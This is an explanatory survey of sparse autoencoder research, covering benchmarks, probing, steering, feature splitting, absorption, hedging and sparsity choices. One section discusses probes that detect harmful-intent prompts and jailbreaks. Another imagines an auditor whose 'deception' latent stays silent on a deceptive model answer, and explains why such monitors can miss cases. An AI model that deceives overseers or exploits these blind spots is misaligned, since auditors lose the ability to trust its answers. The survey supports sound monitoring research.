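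Trained SAEs have passed other controls. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) describes a test that removed the 16 most active latents on a prompt in many combinations and checked whether the sum of their individual effects predicted the combined effect on the model's output. The test was repeated with random rotations, which split the same part of the activation vector along different directions. The predictions were more accurate for latents than for rotated directions in all 18 pairings of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, they left about 2 per cent of the variation in the output unexplained with latents and 12 per cent with rotated directions.

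Trained SAEs also beat random dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). On biomedical matching tasks, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random dictionary of the same size and average sparsity, where a score of 1 means the right match always ranks first.

A model's own neurons or hidden units can be a harder baseline to beat than random directions. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied an SAE to a transformer trained on disease histories and tested how well sets of rules could recover when each feature was active. The median score was 0.70 for the SAE, 0.22 for random directions and 0.75 for the transformer's own thresholded hidden units. However, the SAE reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, whereas the thresholded units did so very badly.

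### Benchmarks for comparing SAEs

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight kinds of evaluation into a standard suite, because it was unclear whether the usual measures had any practical relevance. The suite includes reconstruction and label scores, along with tests such as probing, causal editing and making a model unlearn something. Matryoshka SAEs did well on these tests despite their poor reconstruction, as they had on the artificial data.

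Some of the tests turned out to be unreliable themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's measures and recommended dropping two:

- Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. Researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.
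- Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether ablating latents damages a classifier for one concept and spares classifiers for related concepts. When the test ablated 50 or more latents, scores fell as the SAEs received more training.

The most reliable test was probing on 113 datasets, but the suite as a whole was poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small gain on one of the other 27 scores, from a single training run, could easily be noise.

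### Detecting known concepts

Comparing SAEs with one another also doesn't show whether they are better than simpler tools, such as probes. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need less data and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns than a probe that reads the whole activation vector.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested latents as inputs to classifiers on the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and found the latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 16 or 128 of these latents and compared it with five standard methods that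 used the activation vector directly.

Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have overstated their performance. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples. Given enough balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than when no SAE probes were available.

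SAEs did not help on average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other, although the team had expected them to help more in difficult conditions. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, SAE probes were no better when some training labels were wrong, and often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but that the improvement disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

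Google DeepMind published a similar result in March 2025 on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to safety. Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The test set also contained kinds of jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were absent from training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

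On the unfamiliar prompts, an ordinary linear probe had a probability above 0.999 of ranking a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes using a single latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

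The gap may exist because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, or because the SAE didn't learn the relevant latents. Latents can also fail to fire on some cases they appear to cover. The team found that the SAE discards some useful information. On unfamiliar prompts, linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations. This experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to shift away from fundamental SAE research.

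Both studies used SAEs from the first Gemma Scope collection, released in 2024. Newer designs might do better, but the Matryoshka SAEs in SynthSAEBench still performed worse than supervised probes.

### Steering

SAEs have also done poorly against simple methods of steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, covers both steering and concept detection. According to Chanin's summary of the steering results, SAE latents were less effective than either prompting the model or using difference-in-means. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the steering direction.

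Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. The choice of features could well matter, because a latent's label may not describe its effect on the output.

### Discovering unknown concepts

All these comparisons begin with a concept researchers have already chosen, usually with labelled examples. This suits a linear probe, which learns directly from the labels. An SAE learns without labels, and its latents contain no information that isn't already in the activation vector. SAEs could still be valuable for finding things nobody thought to label.

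The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a related objection in a discussion of DeepMind's results. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment was a poor test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a small gap in performance would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE failed to find an important concept. Nanda agreed that most of the promising applications of SAEs involve discovery and generating hypotheses.

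In DeepMind's own project, for example, the team was looking for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts when it noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The researchers fixed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. That probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

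Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find problems in datasets. One latent predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's labels did, because many of the labels were wrong. But they could also find such problems without an SAE, for instance by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that activated it most strongly. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, another member of the DeepMind team, compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing a model's true concepts. Rajamanoharan is unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources, including ones that use only a model's outputs.

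Marks sees the greatest potential in an intermediate case, where researchers know which concept concerns them but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender because gender and profession always go together in its training data. Without examples that separate the two, researchers cannot train a probe for gender alone, but they can look through the classifier's latents and ablate the ones that seem to be about gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made the task look easier than expected and reduced confidence that the method would work on harder cases, though it did not undermine the argument for trying.

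## What happens to the features as the dictionary grows?

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before training, and the choice affects which concepts the latents represent. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation in general, while a large one has a latent for commas (Baker and Li, 2025, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*). Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately but can lose broad concepts that smaller ones had.

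### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed that one broad latent in a small dictionary often became several narrower latents in a larger one, and called this feature splitting. One of their latents fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "mathematics" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry".

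The loss function explains why extra latents lead to splitting. Suppose a model stores an algebra text as m + a and a geometry text as m + g, where m, a and g are perpendicular directions of length one for "mathematics", "algebra" and "geometry". Both kinds of text are equally common. What the SAE does with them depends on how many latents it can spare, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes:

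- With one latent, the best direction lies between the two texts, along m + a/2 + g/2. The latent fires on both and leaves a squared error of 0.5.
- With two latents, one can point along m + a and the other along m + g. The error falls to zero, and each text needs one latent at strength 1.41 (the square root of 2), for a penalty of 1.41λ.
- With three latents, the SAE could learn m, a and g themselves. But each text would then need two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ.

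The loss is therefore lower if the SAE keeps the two narrow latents and uses the third for something else. Each narrow latent's decoder column contains m, so the reconstruction still encodes that the text is mathematical, but no single latent represents this.

Splitting isn't always a problem. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to find, and a researcher might prefer the pair or a single combined latent, depending on the task.

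### Feature absorption

Some mathematical texts are about neither algebra nor geometry, so a latent for mathematics in general can still be useful in a large dictionary. But it may stop firing on algebra because the algebra latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is harder to notice than splitting because the broad latent is still there and still seems to mean "mathematics".

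To see why training favours it, let p be the direction of a parent concept and c the direction of a child concept. They are perpendicular and have length one, and the parent is present whenever the child is. The model stores a text with only the parent as p and a text with both as p + c. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both texts perfectly in two ways:

| Text | Penalty with latents along p and c | Penalty with latents along p and p + c |
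|---|---|---|
| Parent only | Parent latent at 1: λ | Parent latent at 1: λ |
| Parent and child | Both latents at 1: 2λ | Combined latent at 1.41, parent latent silent: 1.41λ |

The combined latent's decoder column is p + c scaled down to length one, so it needs an activation of 1.41. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ every time the child appears, without reducing reconstruction accuracy, so the solution with absorption has the lower loss.

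The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder row is p − c, its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c, so the latent fires when the parent appears alone but not when the child is also present. Its decoder column is still p.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which decoder columns can have any length, so the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. They also show that the penalty falls steadily as more of the parent's direction moves into the child's latent. It also falls steadily when columns have length one, where moving half of p into the child's latent lowers it to 1.62λ. Training can therefore reach full absorption through a series of small improvements.

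They confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could appear only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents was not the cause.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at 0.22 in a case where both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, where the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. The parent's latent can therefore become unreliable even if the child sometimes appears without the parent.

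### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a concept with clear right answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that contained worked examples with other words and ended with, for example, "dog has the first letter:". They trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's token (here, "dog"), then looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

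Most letters had one or a few latents that clearly matched the probe, but no SAE did as well as the probes. The SAEs with the fewest active latents per token tended to learn latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. Those with the most active latents tended to learn latents that caught most cases but often fired when they shouldn't.

Latent 6510 in a layer-3 SAE seemed to represent "starts with S". It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired instead, and seemed to represent the word "short" in its various forms. Its decoder column had a dot product of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

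To check that this contribution mattered, the researchers ablated latent 1085, which reduced the model's preference for "S" over other letters far more than ablating any other latent did. If they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 first, ablating it had no significant effect. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent labeled "starts with S" did not activate.

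They turned this into a general measure, the absorption rate. For each letter, they identified its main latent, or several if it had split. They then found words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of those latents, and estimated the effect of ablating each of the other latents. They counted a case as absorption if ablating one latent had a much larger effect than ablating any other and that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

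Every SAE tested showed some absorption. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Absorption also occurred in SAEs trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some that fix the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty. In SAEs of that kind, absorption leaves room for another latent to be active.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it excludes cases where several latents share the parent's direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption. Every word has exactly one first letter, and many words have their own latent, so the child concept always implies the parent. Rates for concepts such as deception could be quite different.

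### Why a smaller dictionary is not the answer

Training narrower SAEs might reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it creates another problem. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two related features separately, it mixes some of one feature into the other's latent. The single mathematics latent above, which pointed partly towards algebra and partly towards geometry, is an example.

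This mixing of features is called hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. In one test, an SAE with a single latent was trained on a parent feature and a child feature that was present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The latent's overlap with the child was about a quarter of its overlap with the parent. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the child didn't make the latent fire more often.

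To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had contained parts of other features, they should lose those parts once the features had latents of their own. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred at every width tested, up to 65,536. Making the dictionary wider, however, leads to more absorption.

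### New concepts and new combinations

Splitting and absorption both rearrange information that a smaller dictionary already had. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The largest SAE had a reconstruction error 58 per cent lower than the smallest.

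Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE includes the same information twice, and the researchers can swap the latent for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Trying every combination would take too much computation, so the team instead compared each latent's decoder column in the larger SAE with all the columns in the smaller one. They treated a latent as new if its highest dot product was below 0.7. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the next smaller SAE, which had 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger SAE's.

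Adding the new latents and then swapping the overlapping ones gradually turned one SAE into the next size up. On average, both steps reduced the error. So some of the small SAEs' error came from concepts they had missed altogether. The larger SAEs also used their extra latents to describe information the small ones already captured, but with fewer active latents.

Some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined those latents. The earlier latent for French text about dogs was one such combination, and a larger dictionary has room for more. In the paper's example, a small dictionary covers three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, so only one has to fire.

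Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each column using a few "meta-latents". For an SAE with 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each column. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others.

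The team tested these breakdowns by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of simpler ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the columns, so the meta-latents leave out much of what the latents contain. A sensible breakdown of a column also doesn't show that the model itself combines the concepts in that way.

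Stitching also matches latents by their decoder columns. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical columns and never fire together, or perpendicular columns and always fire together. Splitting can produce milder mismatches. If a latent splits into four with the same column, each accounting for a quarter of its squared activity, each part has a column similarity of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5. In Leask and colleagues' two smallest SAEs, the two kinds of similarity agreed well for the closer matches, so comparing columns was reasonable there, but it may not be for other dictionaries.

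Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They did not test very large SAEs, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that lost parent features return in still larger dictionaries.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Another approach is to change the training so that one dictionary keeps both broad and narrow concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this with nested dictionaries. The main version, which has 65,536 latents, reconstructs each activation vector five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the five errors.

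This penalizes absorption. Suppose the parent latent is among the first 2,048 and the child latent is not. On a text stored as p + c, the first group has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires, because only c is missing. If the parent latent doesn't fire, the error is 2. The child latent can't reduce this error because it isn't used in the first reconstruction.

The team saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent for female names still fired on both.

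On Gemma 2 2B, they compared the design with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. Both SAEs had 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Decoder variance explained by a meta-SAE* | 55% | 42% |

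*From a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents.

The lower meta-SAE score suggests that the Matryoshka latents had less in common with one another. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs performed as well or better on almost all of the team's measures, while other designs often got worse. The main drawbacks of Matryoshka SAEs were slightly less accurate reconstruction and about 50 per cent more training time.

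Some of the evidence for the design is weaker than it first appeared. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, two tests that Chanin later recommended dropping. Baker and Li found that these tests could give opposite results for the same pair of SAEs. The absorption result does not depend on either test, but it comes only from first-letter tasks.

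Matryoshka SAEs are also more prone to hedging. Their first group is in effect a very small SAE, and it can reduce its error by tilting broad latents towards their children. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, whereas absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. They weighted each group's error in the loss 0.75 times as much as the next larger group's. This improved several benchmark scores, but both problems remained. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on how parent and child latents contribute to the reconstruction, and finds more parent-child pairs than earlier SAEs did.

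### Dictionary size and unlearning

Narrow latents can help when the goal is to remove something specific from a model's answers. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) set out to vary only the dictionary size and see how well an SAE could make a model forget one person while remembering others. They trained four models on question-and-answer profiles of invented authors, then trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer.

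For each author to be forgotten, the researchers found the latents that were much more active on questions about that author than about others. They reduced those latents' activations while the model ran, by up to 98 per cent for the most specific latent. Selectivity is the resulting increase in loss on the target author divided by the increase on the others, so a score of 1 means that loss rose equally on both.

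They also measured the overlap between the latents active on the two sets of questions. Among the 2,048 latents that best distinguished the target author, they divided the number active on both sets by the number active on at least one. Lower overlap means the SAE separates the author better.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 latents | Selectivity, 64,000 latents | Overlap, 4,000 latents | Overlap, 64,000 latents |
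|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.972 | 0.455 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.899 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (1 billion) | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.909 | 0.739 |

Larger dictionaries clearly helped in the two biggest models but not in the smallest. The gain for GPT-2 Medium is doubtful because it disappears when the researchers calculate selectivity from median results. The overlap scores are hard to compare across dictionary sizes, since 2,048 latents are half of the smallest dictionary but only 3 per cent of the largest. When the researchers counted all working latents instead, overlap still fell in every model except GPT-2 Small.

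In Llama, the largest dictionary was more selective than the smallest but also did more damage overall. It raised perplexity, which goes up as predictions get worse, by 133 on the target author, compared with 8 for the smallest. On the other authors, it raised perplexity by 24, compared with 3 for the smallest.

For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues made the weight on the sparsity penalty inversely proportional to dictionary size, so the largest SAEs had a sixteenth of the weight of the smallest. They kept the weight fixed for Llama, but the penalty used the average activation. If that average covers all latents, each active latent is still penalized less in a larger dictionary. The results therefore show the combined effect of more latents and, at least in the GPT-2 models, a weaker penalty. The choice of L0 can change the latents even when dictionary size is fixed.

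### When a latent does not fire

Suppose an auditor has found a latent that seems to represent deception, but it does not activate when a model gives a suspicious answer. The model may not be representing deception. But a narrower latent, perhaps for false promises to customers, may have absorbed this case and activated instead. The dictionary may also have no latent for this kind of deception, in which case the model's representation of it would be left in the reconstruction error.

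The more reliably a latent fires on deceptive answers, the stronger the evidence of honesty when it stays silent. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an answer is deceptive, and the latent never fires on honest answers. If it fires on 95 per cent of deceptive answers, silence lowers the chance of deception to about half of one per cent. If it fires on only half of them, silence lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. An absorption rate of 0.49 on a first-letter spelling task shows that such poor coverage is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the rate for deception.

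Repeating the test may not help much, because the misses caused by absorption aren't random. The "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short" because the dictionary had another latent for that word, so more prompts containing "short" would probably have given the same result. An auditor would learn more by testing different kinds of deception. A latent firing is often better evidence than a latent not firing, at least in the sparser SAEs, whose first-letter latents were usually right when active.

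The auditor can also take the dot product of the activation vector with the parent latent's decoder column. In the derivation above, this dot product is 1 on p + c even though the parent latent does not activate, so it would reveal the parent. In a real model, other overlapping directions also affect the dot product, so the auditor would need labelled examples to decide what counts as high. With enough of those, the auditor could train a probe instead, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters. Their probe classified "short" correctly.

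## How do sparsity, architecture, random seed and data change the features?

Two SAEs with the same dictionary size can have quite different latents. The latents also depend on how many can be active at once, how the encoder selects the active ones, and which text and layer the activations come from. Even if all of these stay the same, the random initialisation of the weights affects which latents the SAE learns.

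### Sparsity

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Raising it makes reconstructions more accurate but descriptions longer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, and that SAEs learn the wrong latents when L0 is above or below it.

Suppose a model stores "French" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length one. A fifth of texts contain only the "French" feature, a fifth only "dog", two-fifths both, and a fifth neither. The average text has 1.2 active features, but the SAE can use only one latent per text. If its two latents match the two features, it reconstructs every text perfectly except those with both, where it misses one feature and has a squared error of 1. The average error is then 0.4. If the "French" latent instead points halfway between "French" and "dog", the SAE reconstructs texts with both features exactly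 and has an error of 0.5 on texts with only "French", so the average error falls to 0.1.

Training therefore favours the mixed latent, even though the dictionary has a latent for each feature. This is a form of hedging caused by too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a similar two-feature case that training moves the dictionary away from the correct latents even if it starts with them.

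An SAE whose L0 is too low can mix correlated features together. Researchers tested this with five artificial features, two of them active on average, where one feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and lowered its L0 to 1.8, the latents for the other four features gained some of the correlated feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component of that direction. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the model towards combinations that never occur in ordinary text, which the researchers suspect is one reason SAE steering often works poorly.

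In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, setting L0 to 5 damaged every latent. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often compare designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, but when L0 is low, the wrong dictionary can score better.

An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. The SAE has more active latents than it needs, so it could represent "French" with one latent that tilts towards "dog" and another that tilts away from it. The tilts cancel, which makes the reconstruction perfect even though neither latent is correct. In the 50-feature test, an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steeper decline in a smaller toy model, where SAEs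 found 77 per cent of the well-represented features at an L0 of about 4 but only 15 per cent at about 15.

It is safer to start training with L0 too high than too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the SAE still learned the right features, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so the researchers looked for a sign that latents were mixing features. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder columns should overlap more. In the toy models, average overlap between pairs of columns was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes built from latents worked best near that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers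 conclude that most are too sparse.

The figure of 200 comes from a few layers of two small models and is not a general rule. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. It dropped from 11 to about 7.6 when an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features. A single L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary, since at an L0 of 750 some Gemma latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

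Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off in SynthSAEBench as in the first-letter experiment, with a higher L0 giving fewer missed cases but more false alarms. A penalty on activity may also favour simple features over complex ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which reasoning varies along many dimensions but tends to come with a few steady cues, such as particular words. Representing the cues incurs a smaller penalty, so a latent that separates reasoning from other text may respond only to the cues.

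### Architecture

The original SAE design's penalty on the sum of the activations, called an L1 penalty, makes them too small, as in the earlier worked example. To see by how much, take a single latent whose direction has length one, and suppose the activation vector extends a distance x along it. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(x − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when f = x − λ/2. If x = 3 and λ = 0.5, the best activation is 2.75. The penalty subtracts 0.25 from every activation, so weak ones shrink most in proportion. An activation of 0.5 is halved, and one below 0.25 becomes zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found shrinkage of up to about 25 per cent in Pythia 70M at an L0 of 22.

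Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but separate two jobs. One calculation decides which latents are active and another sets their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the decision. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs drop the L1 penalty and select latents by a rule:

- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that the average is k per token. After training, researchers replace this rule with one threshold for all latents.
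- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which it learns in training. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. It still needs a sparsity penalty, but one that approximates a count of active latents and so barely shrinks strong activations.

The table shows what each rule would do to three latents on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A, before selection: 3, 2, 1 | Token B, before selection: 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
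|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |

TopK activates the same number of latents for every token, though a comma and a famous name probably don't have the same number of features. BatchTopK lets the number vary but compares all activations on one scale. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that tokens with long activation vectors can therefore get a disproportionate number of active latents. JumpReLU can keep one latent's weak but meaningful activation while discarding another's stronger activation that is only noise.

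Differences in architecture have had modest effects in tests. In SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs detected features almost equally well when L0 was 20 or 25. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU did better when L0 was high, perhaps because its thresholds can adjust to each latent. TopK SAEs reconstruct activations much better than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In the toy model from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, TopK's reconstruction error was about a tenth of the L1 design's at a similar L0, but TopK found no more of the true features. The L1 design even did best in one SynthSAEBench variant, where feature strengths varied widely and its decoder columns were the closest to the true directions.

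Small details of the training code can also affect the results. Baker and Li changed six of them, including the initial scale of the decoder, one at a time in SAEs for a one-layer model. Each change shifted at least one standard measure by more than seven times the typical variation between seeds. That variation was tiny, so some of the shifts were small in absolute terms, but a label such as "TopK" doesn't specify every detail that affects the results.

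### Matching pursuit and hierarchies

All of these designs compute every latent's activation in one linear step before applying their rule. This works best when features point in nearly perpendicular directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) examines a case where a parent concept is perpendicular to its children but the children overlap with one another.

For example, suppose the directions for "dog", "poodle" and "terrier" are unit vectors. "Dog" is perpendicular to the other two, which have a dot product of 0.6 with each other. A text represented as "dog" at strength 1 plus "poodle" at strength 2 has dot products of 1 with "dog", 2 with "poodle" and 1.2 with "terrier". A TopK SAE limited to two active latents, with these directions in its encoder, would keep "poodle" and "terrier" and drop "dog".

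A matching-pursuit SAE chooses one latent at a time. It starts with "poodle", which has the largest dot product with the activation vector, and subtracts that latent's contribution. This leaves only "dog" at strength 1. The dot product with "terrier" is now zero, so the SAE chooses "dog" next and reconstructs the original vector exactly.

On artificial data with a hierarchy of this kind, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the overlap among siblings and the separation between levels, while the other designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. But matching-pursuit SAEs detected features poorly on SynthSAEBench, which also has hierarchies. Geometry may explain the difference. In SynthSAEBench, the hierarchy determines which features can be active together, but the feature directions are random and nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap a stronger encoder can exploit is accidental.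 Which test is closer to a language model depends on how the model arranges related concepts.

### Random seed

The random seed sets the initial weights for training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared latents one by one in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the features differed between seeds.

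Researchers trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 900 in the other. To match them, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both directions to length one) of at least 0.7 in each.

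SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had poor labels, but some were easy to understand. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for detection.

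The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty, including Gated SAEs, had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

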